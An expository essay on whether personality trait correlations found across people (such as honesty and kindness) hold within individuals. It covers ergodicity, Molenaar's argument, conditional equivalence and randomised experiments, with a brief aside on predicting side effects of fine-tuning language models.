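# Personality structure between people and within one person, and what it can tell us about language models

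## Two meanings of "these traits go together"

Personality psychology studies the lasting ways in which people differ from one another, and many of its findings are about which traits go together. For example, honest people tend to be kind, and talkative people tend to be happy. Researchers arrive at these findings by comparing many people, so the findings describe how people in a population differ, not how any one person changes. Readers easily miss this distinction and assume that somebody who becomes more honest will also become kinder. That could be false of every individual in a population, even if the honest people in it tend to be kind.

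There is decent evidence that honest people tend to be kind. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues had 173 students and community members rate themselves on 41 statements covering six moral traits. Honesty correlated with compassion at 0.46, and all fifteen pairs of traits correlated positively, from 0.17 (compassion and temperance) to 0.68 (moral concern and general morality). These correlations may partly reflect how people like to see themselves. Ratings of the same people by friends and relatives agreed only weakly with the self-ratings, at 0.20 for honesty and 0.15 for compassion. Even at face value, the 0.46 is not direct evidence of what happens when somebody becomes more honest, because nobody in the study rated themselves twice.

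### Traits, correlations and factors

A trait is a lasting tendency that differs between people, such as honesty. A state is how someone thinks, feels or acts at one moment or on one day. Psychologists describe both in the same terms, so a usually honest person can be described as dishonest on a particular afternoon.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two measures go together, with 0 meaning no linear relation. To compute one, a researcher takes each score's distance from an average and checks whether scores above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual correlation* (Hamaker and Hoekstra, 2025) explains that the result depends heavily on which average the researcher uses. For example, a woman might usually score 7 on a kindness scale, in a population whose average is 4. On a day when she scores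 6, she is less kind than usual but still kinder than the average person. A researcher who wants to know how traits go together across people uses distances from the population's average, and one who wants to know how they go together across this woman's days uses distances from her own.

Traits often correlate in clusters. Factor analysis explains such a cluster with an unobserved variable, called a factor. A measure's loading is the strength of its link to the factor. When two measures correlate only because they share a single factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The six moral traits studied by Helzer and colleagues come close to this. One factor covered 57% of the variance in the traits, and the loadings calculated from their figures are about 0.71 for honesty and 0.64 for compassion. The product is 0.45, almost exactly the correlation they observed between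 those two traits.

The best-known personality factors are the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They summarise how people's ratings on many personality-describing words differ. Honesty fits a little awkwardly among them, and a rival six-factor model, HEXACO, gives it a factor of its own (honesty–humility). According to *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity*, the traits that define this factor are only peripherally related to Big Five agreeableness.

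The evidence for the Big Five comes from comparing people, so it does not show that the five factors exist inside each person. If the same five factors appear repeatedly in representative samples of Germans, *Beyond nomothetics and idiographics* (Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues, 2025) would call that a generalisation about the German population as a whole, which need not hold for any particular German. A factor may also be only a summary of the measures that go into it. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* (Sun and Schwitzgebel, 2025) leaves that possibility open for general morality.

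### The data box

The psychologist Raymond Cattell pictured all the data one could collect about personality as a box with three dimensions: persons, variables and occasions. Fixing the variables, for example as honesty and kindness, leaves a grid of persons by occasions. *Intra-individual versus inter-individual variation* (Hamaker, 2024) uses the box to compare two kinds of data: a cross-section, which is a slice containing many persons on one occasion, and a time series, which is a slice containing one person on many occasions.

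Cattell factor-analysed both, calling the analysis of many persons R-technique and the analysis of one person over many occasions P-technique. In 1947, when practically every published factor analysis compared persons, Cattell, Cattell and Rhymer made the first attempt at P-technique in *P-Technique Demonstrated in Determining Psychophysiological Source Traits in a Normal Individual*. From one person's repeated psychological and physiological measurements they extracted a fatigue factor and several others, which they judged easy to match to personality factors already known from R-technique. This was an encouraging sign that the two techniques might show the same structure, but it came from one person, and the investigators matched the factors by judgement. Repeated measurement was also laborious, and Revelle and Wilt, in *Analyzing dynamic data*, date the wide use of such data to roughly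 the past thirty years.

### What a cross-section mixes together

A cross-section reflects both differences between people and variation within each person, because the survey reaches each person on a particular day, when they may be more or less honest than usual.

Write X for a person's honesty score on the day of the survey and Y for the kindness score. Each is the person's own long-run average plus that day's deviation from it:

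X = a + d

Y = b + e

Here a and b are the personal averages, and d and e are the deviations. The covariance of two measures is the average product of their distances from their means (a correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1). Multiplying out gives four terms:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(a, b) + Cov(a, e) + Cov(d, b) + Cov(d, e)

The two middle terms vanish. A person's deviations average out to zero by definition, and they do so for people with high averages and people with low ones alike, so across the population averages and deviations do not covary. Cov(d, e) is the mean, over all persons, of each person's own covariance across days. So:

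cross-sectional covariance = between-person covariance + average within-person covariance

To get correlations one more quantity is necessary, the intraclass correlation or ICC, which is the share of a measure's variance that lies between people. An ICC of 0.7 for honesty means that 70% of the variance in honesty scores comes from stable differences between people and 30% from everything that varies within them, including measurement error. Dividing the covariances by the standard deviations of X and Y then gives

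r_cross = r_b·√(ICCx·ICCy) + r_w·√((1 − ICCx)(1 − ICCy))

where r_b is the correlation of people's personal averages and r_w is the correlation of their deviations, pooled over everybody. Hamaker (2024), in *The Curious Case of the Cross-Sectional Correlation*, derives this expression, which was already well known in parts of the literature. Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models*, cite several earlier sources for it and draw attention to a limiting case: when people do not differ in their averages at all, the cross-sectional correlation is simply the within-person one.

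Suppose that people who are more honest on average are also clearly kinder on average, with r_b = 0.6. Suppose also that within people the relation runs the other way, perhaps because someone's most candid days are also the tactless ones, with r_w = −0.3. Let both ICCs be 0.7. Then

r_cross = 0.6 × 0.7 + (−0.3) × 0.3 = 0.42 − 0.09 = 0.33

A researcher with one survey sees a positive correlation of 0.33 and correctly concludes that honest people tend to be kind, but can't tell from it that the same people are less kind than usual on their more honest days. The figures are invented, but some associations do reverse between the two levels, and an ICC of 0.7 is realistic for some states. *Temporal Dynamics Between State Attachment Security, Avoidance, and Anxiety* gives ICCs between 0.48 and 0.76 for people's repeated reports of how secure, avoidant or anxious they felt in their relationships.

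We can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the survey's correlation of 0.33. If both ICCs are still 0.7, every within-person correlation from −1 to 1 is compatible with the survey. A between-person correlation of 0.04 would produce the 0.33 if honesty and kindness rose and fell in perfect step within people (r_w = 1), and a between-person correlation of 0.90 would produce it if they moved in perfect opposition (r_w = −1).

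A typical personality questionnaire contains even less information about fluctuation than this. Respondents describe what they are like in general, so they do the averaging themselves, and their answers mostly reflect a and b. The 0.46 that Helzer and colleagues report is therefore a reasonable, if noisy, estimate of a between-person correlation, but their data contain almost no information about how the honesty of their 173 participants varied from day to day. Hamaker and Hoekstra point out more generally that the period a question covers affects how far the answer reflects a passing state or an enduring feature. They add that one can generalise safely from the group to the individual only under ergodicity, a strict condition that is central to the best-known mathematical argument in this debate.

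The pooled r_w in the formula need not be the correlation of any actual person, or even the average of everyone's correlations. In one numerical example, Hamaker's *cross sectional correlation* gives everybody a within-person covariance of 1 but makes half the population steady (a variance of 1.25 on both measures) and half volatile (a variance of 5). The steady people then each have a correlation of 0.8 and the volatile people 0.2. The average is 0.5, but the pooled r_w is 0.32 because the volatile people contribute more of the variance.

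The two weights add up to one only when the two ICCs are equal. If one measure has an ICC of 0.1 and the other 0.9, both weights are 0.3. With r_b at 0.5 and r_w at 0.32, the cross-sectional correlation is then about 0.25, lower than both r_b and r_w. So the correlation in a survey can be weak even when the relation is stronger at both levels.

### Four questions

Someone who asks whether honesty and kindness go together may have any of four questions in mind:

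- Who differs from whom? Are people who are more honest than others also kinder than others?
- How does one person fluctuate? Is someone kinder than usual on days when he or she is more honest than usual?
- How does one person develop over years? If someone's usual level of honesty rises between the ages of 20 and 40, does the usual level of kindness rise too?
- What happens when someone intervenes? If a parent, a therapist or an experimenter makes a person more honest, does kindness follow?

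In the formula, r_b describes differences between people and r_w describes fluctuation within a person. Development has no term, because the derivation treats a and b as fixed for each person, and development is a change in a and b. Two traits may therefore be related differently over days than over decades. Someone who tells a hard truth may be less kind that day, but could still become both more truthful and more considerate over twenty years.

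Whether intervening on one trait would change another is a separate question, because it is about causes. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) uses the example of talkativeness and happiness. If talkative people are happier, the reason may be some stable third factor, such as their childhood circumstances. Comparing a person's talkative days with the same person's quiet days rules out that explanation, because a childhood does not vary from day to day (provided its influence stays constant over the study). But the comparison doesn't rule out causes that do vary from day to day, such as parties. A party makes people both talkative and happy, so the two would go together across days even if talking had no effect on mood.

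An experimenter could instead randomly assign many people to spend one day being either talkative or quiet, then compare the two groups that evening. Each person contributes a single day, so the data are purely between-person, but they still give an estimate of the causal effect. Rohrer and Murayama conclude that within-person data are neither necessary nor sufficient for learning about causes, though often very helpful. The experiment estimates only the average effect over the group, not the effect on any one person, because nobody can spend the same day both ways. It also assumes that the intervention changes only talkativeness, which is seldom true of real interventions.

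Effects that randomised interventions produce within people do not always carry over to differences between people either. *Experiments in Daily Life* (Neubauer, Koval and colleagues, 2025) examines when they do.

Some AI researchers face the intervention question when they fine-tune language models. A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as honest answers to awkward questions, and developers would like to know in advance what else it will change. Correlations between human traits might help them predict this, because the model learned from writing by and about people. If the honest people in that writing are mostly kind, training a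 model to be more honest might also make it kinder, and training it on one vice might bring out others. But fine-tuning is an intervention on a single system, whereas the correlation of 0.46 between honesty and compassion describes how 173 people differed from one another.

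## The mathematical argument that group structure need not describe any individual

Psychologists argued over whether comparisons between people can explain how one person works long before anyone applied mathematics to the question. William Stern, who founded the psychology of individual differences, held that variation between people and variation within a person were equally important, according to *Rating scales institutionalise a network of logical errors and conceptual problems*. Most of the field went on to study variation between people. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* attributes this to rating scales, new statistics and mass testing in the American military during the First World War, and criticizes psychologists for continuing to interpret the results as facts about individuals.

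Several psychologists objected to the neglect of individuals. In the 1930s Gordon Allport popularised the word *idiographic* for the study of a single individual, as opposed to *nomothetic* for the search for general laws. Cattell included both variation between people and variation within one person in his data box. From the early 1980s James Lamiell argued that statistics about how people differ describe populations and not the persons in them. These objections had little effect on practice. According to *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Peter Molenaar, a specialist in statistical methods for psychology, was apparently the first to connect the problem with ergodicity, a concept from physics. He did this in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). He concluded that "psychometrics and statistical modeling as we now know it in psychology are incomplete", because they lack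 the scientific study of the individual (quoted in Hamaker and Schuurman, *Ergodicity in psychology*, 2025).

### Time averages and ensemble averages

Ergodic theory began with gases. To find the average speed of the molecules in a sealed container at a fixed temperature, a physicist could in principle follow one molecule for a very long time, which gives a time average, or measure all the molecules at one instant, which gives an ensemble average. The ensemble is the whole collection of trajectories. *State Space Techniques in Structural Equation Modeling* (Molenaar, 2003) roughly describes the ergodic hypothesis as the claim that the two averages are equal.

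The time average of kindness is one person's average over many days, and the ensemble average is everyone's average on one day. For many human characteristics, it would be strange if the two were equal. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* points out that if smoking were ergodic, a survey in which 20% of people smoked would mean that everyone smokes for 20% of their life.

In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved a theorem that establishes when a time average equals an ensemble average. It applies to a system whose state changes by a fixed rule, with a probability distribution over the states that the rule leaves unchanged. From almost every starting state, the time average of any quantity with a finite average settles to some value, which may depend on where the system started. That value equals the ensemble average, the average over the whole distribution, if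 the system is ergodic. A system is ergodic if its states do not divide into separate regions, each with positive probability, that it can never leave. A population of people with different usual levels of kindness does divide in this way, because an unkind person's record will not turn into a kind person's, however long a researcher follows them.

Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, applies the idea to psychology. He replaces a molecule's position with a person's scores on every measurable psychological variable. These scores are the coordinates of a point in a high-dimensional "behaviour space". The point traces a trajectory over time, and the population is an ensemble of such trajectories. A researcher picks a few variables and pools the scores either across people at a fixed time (Cattell's R-technique) or across time for a fixed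 person (P-technique). Both calculations use the same variables and the same ensemble, so we can ask when they give the same answer.

Molenaar answers this for Gaussian processes, in which the scores at all times jointly follow a normal distribution. The means and covariances, including those between scores at different times, fully determine such a process.

### The equality in symbols

Let y_i(t) be the column of person i's scores at time t, for example honesty above kindness. Averaging over T occasions gives that person's means and covariances:

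m_i = (1/T) · Σ_t y_i(t)

C_i = (1/T) · Σ_t [y_i(t) − m_i][y_i(t) − m_i]′

The prime turns a column into a row, so C_i is a square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. Averaging over N people at time t gives the population's means and covariances on that occasion:

m(t) = (1/N) · Σ_i y_i(t)

C(t) = (1/N) · Σ_i [y_i(t) − m(t)][y_i(t) − m(t)]′

For group results to hold for each individual, it must be true that, as T and N grow without limit,

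m_i = m(t) and C_i = C(t), for every person i and every time t.

The left-hand sides do not depend on the day, and the right-hand sides do not depend on the person. Both equalities can therefore hold for every person and day only if every person has the same means and covariances (a form of homogeneity) and the population's means and covariances are the same on every day (a form of stationarity).

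Molenaar's own conditions are stricter. For homogeneity, each person's trajectory "has to obey exactly the same dynamical laws". In factor analysis, this means that everybody has the same number of factors and the same loadings, error variances and correlations between factors. For stationarity, *Advances in Dynamic Factor Analysis of Psychological Processes* (Molenaar and Ram, 2009) requires a constant mean, with no trends or cycles, and covariances between occasions that depend only on the time between them. For example, a person's kindness on one day has to predict their kindness on the next equally well in January and in June.

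Together these conditions guarantee the equality for Gaussian processes, but it can also hold when individual trajectories are not stationary. Suppose everybody's mood follows the same weekly cycle, with starting days spread evenly over the population. On any given day, the population then contains the same mix of moods that one person goes through in a week, so the average across people equals each person's average over the week, even though nobody's expected mood is constant. In 2003, Molenaar left room for special cases by describing stationarity as sufficient and calling a Gaussian process without it "almost certainly non-ergodic" (ACNE).

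### How each condition fails

The simplest violation is a difference in averages. Suppose that half of a population averages 7 on both honesty and kindness, and the other half averages 3 on both. Everyone's scores fluctuate with a variance of 1, and within each person the fluctuations in honesty are uncorrelated with those in kindness. In a survey on any day, the mean of each trait is 5, which is nobody's average. The variance of each trait is also 5, with 1 coming from the fluctuations and 4 from the averages, which lie two points either side of the mean. The covariance is 4, so the correlation in the survey is 4/5 = 0.8, while each person's correlation over time is 0. This happens even though nobody's average changes over time and everyone's scores fluctuate by the same rules.

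The standard theory of mental tests allows for differences like this. A person's true score is the average they would get over endless independent repetitions of the test, and people may differ both in this average and in how widely their scores scatter around it. Molenaar considers a person whose scores don't scatter, taking a test with a reliability of 0.80 in the population. The usual estimate of the true score is 0.8 times the observed score plus 0.2 times the population mean. If this person scores 130 and the population mean is 100, the estimate is 124. That is six points too low, because the formula uses the test's reliability in the population, while this person's scores are perfectly reliable.

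People may also have the same averages but different loadings. Suppose one factor with a variance of 1, such as how confident someone feels that day, influences both honesty and kindness. Honesty has a loading of 0.8 for everyone. Kindness has a loading of 0.8 for three-quarters of people and −0.8 for the rest, who become more honest and less kind as their confidence grows. If the error variances are 0.36, both measures have a variance of 1, and the correlation within each person is 0.64 in the majority and −0.64 in the minority. The survey correlation is 0.75 × 0.64 − 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32, which is half the correct size for most people and has the wrong sign for the others. Hamaker and Schuurman give a more realistic example, adapted from a study of schoolchildren by Schmitz and Skinner. Some children put in more effort after feeling in control of their work, and others relaxed and put in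 less.

A learning trend makes the correlation within each person differ from the correlation across people, even when everybody is identical. Suppose pupils practise two unrelated skills, and each pupil's score on each skill at session t is t plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. At any one session the correlation across pupils is 0, because only the noise differs between them. Over ten sessions, the rising level adds 8.25 to the variance of each skill and to their covariance, so each pupil's own correlation is 8.25/9.25, or about 0.89. Over twenty sessions it is 0.97, and the covariance keeps growing as long as the pupils keep improving. Subtracting the trend would bring the correlation within each pupil to 0 as well, which is a simple case of what some methodologists call conditional equivalence.

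Molenaar regards learning, development and adaptation as almost always non-stationary. How much this matters depends on the period studied, and Hamaker and Schuurman accept that a process may be approximately stationary for a while. Someone's honesty might vary around a steady level for a month and still change considerably over twenty years.

### Why one factor model can fit people who all differ

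Researchers usually judge a factor model by its fit, meaning how closely the covariances it implies match those in the sample. A standard factor model assumes the same loadings for everybody. Molenaar showed with simulated data that such a model can fit acceptably with only a few factors, even when every person has different loadings. He gave each simulated person a separate factor model, with personal loadings and error variances and, in the more extreme simulations, a personal number of factors. He then generated scores from these models, pooled them across people and fitted the standard model. In a 2007 review, he reported excellent fits to data from personal loadings and error variances, for cross-sectional and longitudinal factor models and for the genetic factor models used in twin studies.

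In *The relationship between the structure of interindividual and intraindividual variability* (2003), Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade reformulated an objection by developmental systems theorists, who doubted that behaviour genetics is relevant to the study of development. Behaviour geneticists infer the influence of genes and environment from differences between people, and they normally assume that the same factor model holds for everyone.

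Kelderman and Molenaar supplied a mathematical explanation for the good fit in *The effect of individual differences in factor loadings* (2007). Consider a model with one factor, whose variance is 1. Person i's loading on measure j varies normally around a population mean λ_j with variance δ_j, and a person's loading on one measure is independent of his or her loading on any other. The error variance is θ_j. For data pooled across people, the covariance of two different measures and the variance of one measure are then

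Cov(y_j, y_k) = λ_j · λ_k

Var(y_j) = λ_j² + δ_j + θ_j

The covariances are exactly what they would be if everybody had the average loadings. The differences between people's loadings affect the variances instead, adding δ_j to the error variance θ_j. Factor analysis estimates the error variance from the data, so the estimate comes out as θ_j + δ_j and the model fits perfectly. The differences also give the scores heavier tails than a normal distribution has, but standard factor analysis uses only the variances and covariances. Kelderman and Molenaar found that the usual likelihood-ratio test of fit has little power to detect varying loadings.

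The differences can be large. Suppose the loadings on every measure have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6 across people, and the error variance is 0.28. A factor analyst would estimate loadings of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.64, and would find nothing wrong with the model. Yet about 16% of people have a negative loading on any given measure. Any given pair of measures tends to move in opposite directions over time in about 27% of people, even though the two measures have a correlation of 0.36 in the survey.

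This result depends on the loadings varying independently. If people with a high loading on honesty also tend to have a high loading on kindness, the covariance gains an extra term and the proof no longer applies. According to Molenaar, a standard model may still fit acceptably, but its loadings will not match the population's average loadings.

So good fit is poor evidence that people share a factor structure. Molenaar chose how much the simulated people would differ, so the simulations are not evidence that real people differ this much. His argument about real people was biological. He argued that neural networks partly organise themselves as they grow, which produces differences that neither genes nor environment explain. He cited Gerald Edelman's observation that the connections on the two sides of one person's brainstem differ as much as those on the same side in different people. This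 makes some heterogeneity plausible, but we can't infer from it how much people's loadings on honesty or kindness differ. Repeated measurements of individuals are a more direct test, and Molenaar and Campbell used daily Big Five ratings for this in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*.

### What psychologists mean by "ergodic"

In a pure gas all the molecules obey the same laws, so a physicist can assume homogeneity. The difficult question is whether one molecule's trajectory passes through the available states in the right proportions. In psychology, homogeneity is the most doubtful condition, and Molenaar uses "ergodic" for a property of a whole population of different systems. He acknowledged that his sketch of the physicists' ergodic hypothesis left out all the interesting issues.

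Other psychologists use "ergodic" more loosely. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* calls a process ergodic if the patterns across individuals are equivalent to those within individuals over time. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* applies the term to pairs of variables, and would call height and weight ergodic if their correlation across people equalled their correlation within one growing child. A growing child's height is not stationary, and people differ in average height, so this example would violate both of Molenaar's conditions.

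Hamaker and Schuurman, by contrast, keep to a strict definition of ergodicity. They imagine a study in which a drink reduces everyone's anxiety by the same amount, but people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are. They classify this process as non-ergodic solely because these averages differ. A finding that some trait is "non-ergodic" could therefore mean only that people have different averages, or it could mean that the trait works differently in each person.

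Some authors also credit the theorem with more than Birkhoff proved. He assumed a distribution that stays the same over time, so his theorem does not cover a developing child. Yet *Statistics is not measurement* asserts that mathematicians in the 1930s used ergodic theorems to prove that ergodicity does not hold for cases that vary, change and develop. Showing the mismatch between group and individual in such cases requires a calculation like the one for the pupils.

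### How much the argument proves

Molenaar's argument proves that a correlation or factor structure found across people need not hold within any of them, and that one found within a person need not hold across the population. He has sometimes put the conclusion more strongly, writing in 2015 that without ergodicity there is "no lawful relation" between the two kinds of result. With Ram he wrote that there is no *a priori* relationship, which is easier to defend. Even when people have different averages, the covariance in a survey still includes the average covariance within people, and that is a lawful relation. But we can't infer anything about the within-person part from the between-person part alone, because the two can vary independently. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) illustrates this with simulations and analytic results.

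The argument doesn't determine how large the mismatch is in any given case, and a population can be non-ergodic even when the mismatch is trivial. If we take the population whose loadings had a standard deviation of 0.6, reduce that to 0.05, and raise the error variance from 0.28 to 0.64, the population is still heterogeneous and therefore non-ergodic. But about 95% of its members now have a within-person correlation between 0.31 and 0.41, close to the survey's 0.36. The survey's covariances are the same as before, and its variances are almost the same. A factor analyst would therefore get practically identical results from the two populations, even though the group correlation has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of the people in the original population and describes nearly everyone in the new one.

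Group data can still help us learn about individuals when processes are non-ergodic. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, agree with Molenaar that direct statistical inference between the group and individual levels is generally impossible. But they point out that scientists discovered that smoking causes cancer, a process inside individual bodies, largely by comparing people. Molenaar also seeks generalisations, but he would analyse each person's time series first and then look for what holds across people.

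## When group data can still inform about individuals

Some critics go further than Molenaar and deny that group data can inform us about individuals at all. In *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, Jana Uher and eleven co-authors argue that mathematicians proved that sample findings generalise to single cases "only if" homogeneity and stationarity hold, and that people don't meet these conditions. Two of the co-authors, Craig Speelman and Marek McGann, therefore call it a fallacy to assume that sample findings could inform us about individuals.

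This conclusion doesn't follow from ergodic theory. The "only if" is correct for someone who wants everything to generalise at once, as in Birkhoff's theorem. But psychologists usually want to generalise one finding, such as a correlation, and a single finding can hold at both levels without ergodicity. Suppose people differ in their average honesty and kindness, and these averages correlate at 0.5. Suppose also that within every person the daily deviations correlate at 0.5. If the two traits have the same ICC, a survey gives

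r_cross = 0.5 × ICC + 0.5 × (1 − ICC) = 0.5

The population is non-ergodic, because people's averages differ, yet the survey's correlation is correct for everyone in it.

In the two-page letter *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (2019), Adolf and Fried argued that ergodicity is one end of a continuum, and that partial agreement between the group and individual levels can support more limited inferences. They were responding to Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, who had found two to four times as much variance within individuals as within groups and had written, in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, that group findings generalise only if a process is ergodic. The subtitle of *Reply to Adolf and Fried*, by Medaglia, Jeronimus and Fisher (2019), refers to both conditional equivalence and "imperatives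 for person-level science".

The best answer to Adolf and Fried is probably in the original article, where Fisher and colleagues asked researchers to test explicitly whether processes are equivalent at the group and individual levels. Researchers can't tell from a survey whether its population resembles the convenient one above, so they need further evidence to generalise from a group to its members. But this doesn't show that group data are uninformative.

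### Conditional equivalence

Researchers can get further evidence by looking for the specific reasons the two levels disagree. Voelkle, Brose and colleagues (2014), in *Toward a unified framework for the study of between-person and within-person structures*, give the example of measuring anxiety by nervousness, trembling and sweating. Trembling is a poor sign of anxiety in someone with Parkinson's disease, and sweating is a poor sign on a hot day. A researcher who ignores these facts will find that the three measures correlate differently across people than within some of them. Accounting for the disease and the weather may remove the difference.

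Formally, they divide the parameters of a statistical model into those that both levels share (θ_c) and those that belong to only one level (θ_u). A trend over time, for example, belongs to the within-person level. Person i and occasion t are conditionally equivalent if

θ_c(i) | θ_u(i) = θ_c(t) | θ_u(t)

where the vertical bar means "after controlling for". If the equality holds for every person and occasion with nothing to control for, the equivalence is unconditional.

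Voelkle and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 100 people who all followed the same one-factor model over 80 days. They compared each person's record with the cross-section on each day, making 8,000 comparisons. At a 1% significance level, about 99% of comparisons should show no significant difference if the two structures are the same. They then added one complication at a time.

| Complication | No significant difference, before controlling | After controlling |
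| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6% | – |
| Autoregression: 0.8 of each day's factor level carries over to the next | 85.2% | 99.2% |
| Subgroups: factor variance of 4 in half the people, 1 in the rest | 62.7% | 98.9% |
| Linear trend: a rise of about four units over the 80 days | 9.8% | 99.1% |
| Cycle: a 30-day rise and fall | 85.3% | 98.3% |

The linear trend was the most serious problem because each person's average over the whole period matched the population's average only near the middle of it. Autoregression differs from the other problems because it can leave the process ergodic. If each day affects the next by the same stable rule for everyone, a long enough record of one person will match the cross-section. But over 80 days, a run of good or bad days can pull someone's average well away from its long-run value, and a test that assumes the days are independent will wrongly flag this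 as a real difference.

The investigators knew what to control for in these simulations because they had built it in, so their real example is more informative. In the COGITO study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 rated how attentive, interested and alert they felt in about 100 daily sessions. Voelkle and colleagues fitted a one-factor model of attentiveness and compared each person's structure over time with the structure across people on each occasion. Only two of the 10,100 comparisons showed no significant difference. After they subtracted each person's own average, the share with no significant difference rose to 31%. Allowing for carry-over from one day to the next raised it to 42%, and analysing men and women separately raised it to about 54%. People still varied a lot. One woman's structure matched the cross-section on almost every occasion, while another's never did.

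Voelkle and colleagues describe using group data to learn about individuals as a glass that is half full or half empty. It seems less promising to me for anyone who has only a survey.

Two structures can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. More importantly, subtracting each person's average removes the stable differences between people that a trait questionnaire is meant to measure. For honesty and kindness, it would remove most of what produces the correlation of 0.46. It also requires repeated measurements of each person, so it can't be used in a study that measured everybody once. Voelkle and colleagues acknowledge that if all the variance on a measure comes from stable differences, removing them leaves nothing to compare. They also warn against controlling for too much. Everyone's genome is different, so controlling for whole genomes would "explain" every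 difference between people and make the test meaningless.

### Measuring the same thing in everyone

Comparing the two levels also requires a questionnaire that measures the same thing in different people and on different days. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. For answers Y, a factor η and any other variable X, such as the person or the day, it means that

f(Y | η, X) = f(Y | η)

where f is a probability distribution. Once we know someone's level on the factor, X gives no further information about how they will answer. Suppose two people are equally agreeable, but one cares more about making a good impression and so claims to be more helpful. The question about helpfulness then violates invariance between persons. If one person gives lower ratings of helpfulness when in a bad mood, although their agreeableness hasn't changed, it violates invariance within that person.

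In a factor model, each answer is an intercept plus a loading times the factor, plus error. Strict invariance requires the same intercepts, loadings and error variances for every person and occasion. If only the loadings are equal, researchers can still compare how the factor fluctuates in different people, but differences in people's answers may not reflect differences in their levels of the factor.

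Measurement invariance is a weaker condition than ergodicity because it allows the factor itself to be higher or more changeable in some people than in others. Correlations across people can therefore differ from correlations within a person even when invariance holds. In the earlier example, people averaged either 7 or 3 on both traits, and the correlation was 0.8 in the survey but 0 within each person. That population satisfies strict invariance if the factor never changes within a person and the daily fluctuations are all measurement error.

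### Randomised experiments

Experimenters have a way of controlling for differences between people without measuring them. Let Y_i(1) be how kind person i would be after a course in honesty, and Y_i(0) how kind the same person would be without it. The effect on that person is

τ_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

As with the talkative and quiet days, assigning people to the course at random lets an experimenter estimate only the average of τ_i. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything else, including their usual kindness. Adolf and Fried describe randomisation as conditioning by design, which they say allows researchers to interpret a treatment effect as an effect within the average person if the effect is stable over time.

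The average person may resemble few real people. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) recall a famous crowd whose average guess of an ox's weight was the correct 1,197 pounds, although only one person had guessed that number. Similarly, an average gain of one point in kindness could mean that everyone gained a point, or that half gained three points and half lost one. *The hidden complexity of the simple world of basic experimental psychology* likewise argues that a teaching method that raises average performance may do nothing for some pupils and harm others.

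An average effect limits what the individual effects can be, as Borsboom and Haslbeck point out. If the average gain is one point and nobody can gain more than four, at least a quarter of people must have gained something. An identical effect on everyone would shift the whole distribution of scores without changing its shape, so a clear difference in spread between treated and untreated groups is evidence that the effects vary, though equal spreads don't prove that the effects are the same.

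When every participant goes through both conditions, researchers can count how many show the effect. *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)* describes such a count for successful replications of nine famous psychology experiments. In seven of them the effect appeared in more than 80% of participants, and in the other two it appeared in 70% and 64%. About half of participants would differ in the expected direction by chance alone, so 64% is not very impressive. McManus and colleagues reanalysed other data and found that statistically significant effects were often not widespread. Whether an average describes most people therefore varies from one experiment to another. The seven results above 80% are evidence against the claim that sample findings can't inform us about individuals, though researchers needed data on individuals to establish them.

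### Prediction and selection

Many practical questions are about differences between people in the first place. A college may want to know whether applicants with high scores on a numerical test will do better than other applicants, and it doesn't need to know what would happen if one applicant's score rose. Between-person correlations are the right evidence for this. If honesty and compassion correlate at 0.46 and the scores are jointly normal, the more honest of two randomly chosen people is also the more compassionate about 65% of the time:

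1/2 + arcsin(0.46)/π ≈ 0.65

That is a modest but real improvement on a coin toss, and it concerns two particular people.

In *On Persons, Populations, and Causal Mechanisms Some Critical Reflections on Lundh (2023)*, Lamiell (2024) objects that population studies, even experiments, produce "inherently demographic" knowledge. In *Person, Population, Mechanism*, Lundh (2024) defends the study of populations as a branch of psychology in its own right. They disagree partly about what counts as psychology, and the 65% is equally useful whether we call it psychology or demography. *How should we investigate variation* warns that in research on social media and well-being, focusing on how much the relation varies from person to person can distract researchers from generalising from their sample to the population.

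Lamiell's objection is stronger when people use such a correlation to justify an intervention. If honest people tend to be kinder, an employer has reason to expect kinder staff from hiring honest applicants, but not from training existing staff to be honest.

### Testing a theory of the individual with a survey

Group data can also test a theory about what happens inside one person, if the theory is precise enough to predict how such people would differ from one another. Borsboom and Haslbeck show this with a computational model of panic disorder by Robinaugh and colleagues. In the model, bodily arousal such as a racing heart makes a person feel threatened, and feeling threatened increases arousal. The more dangerous the person believes arousal to be, the stronger this loop is, and a strong enough loop produces a panic attack. The body's own regulation eventually brings arousal back down.

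The person may also flee, which reduces the sense of threat. But people who flee tend to conclude that fleeing averted a disaster, and so become more afraid of arousal, while those who stay can learn that the attack passes by itself. The attacks last minutes, while these beliefs change over days or weeks.

Borsboom and Haslbeck simulated four weeks in the lives of 500 people who differed only in their initial beliefs, chosen so that about 20% would develop panic disorder. They could use the same simulation to calculate how threat and arousal predicted each other from minute to minute in one person, and how five symptoms correlated across all 500 people. They also related these minute-to-minute effects to symptoms, and found that people in whom threat had a stronger effect on later arousal tended to have more symptoms. Researchers can compare each of these patterns with real data of the same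 kind.

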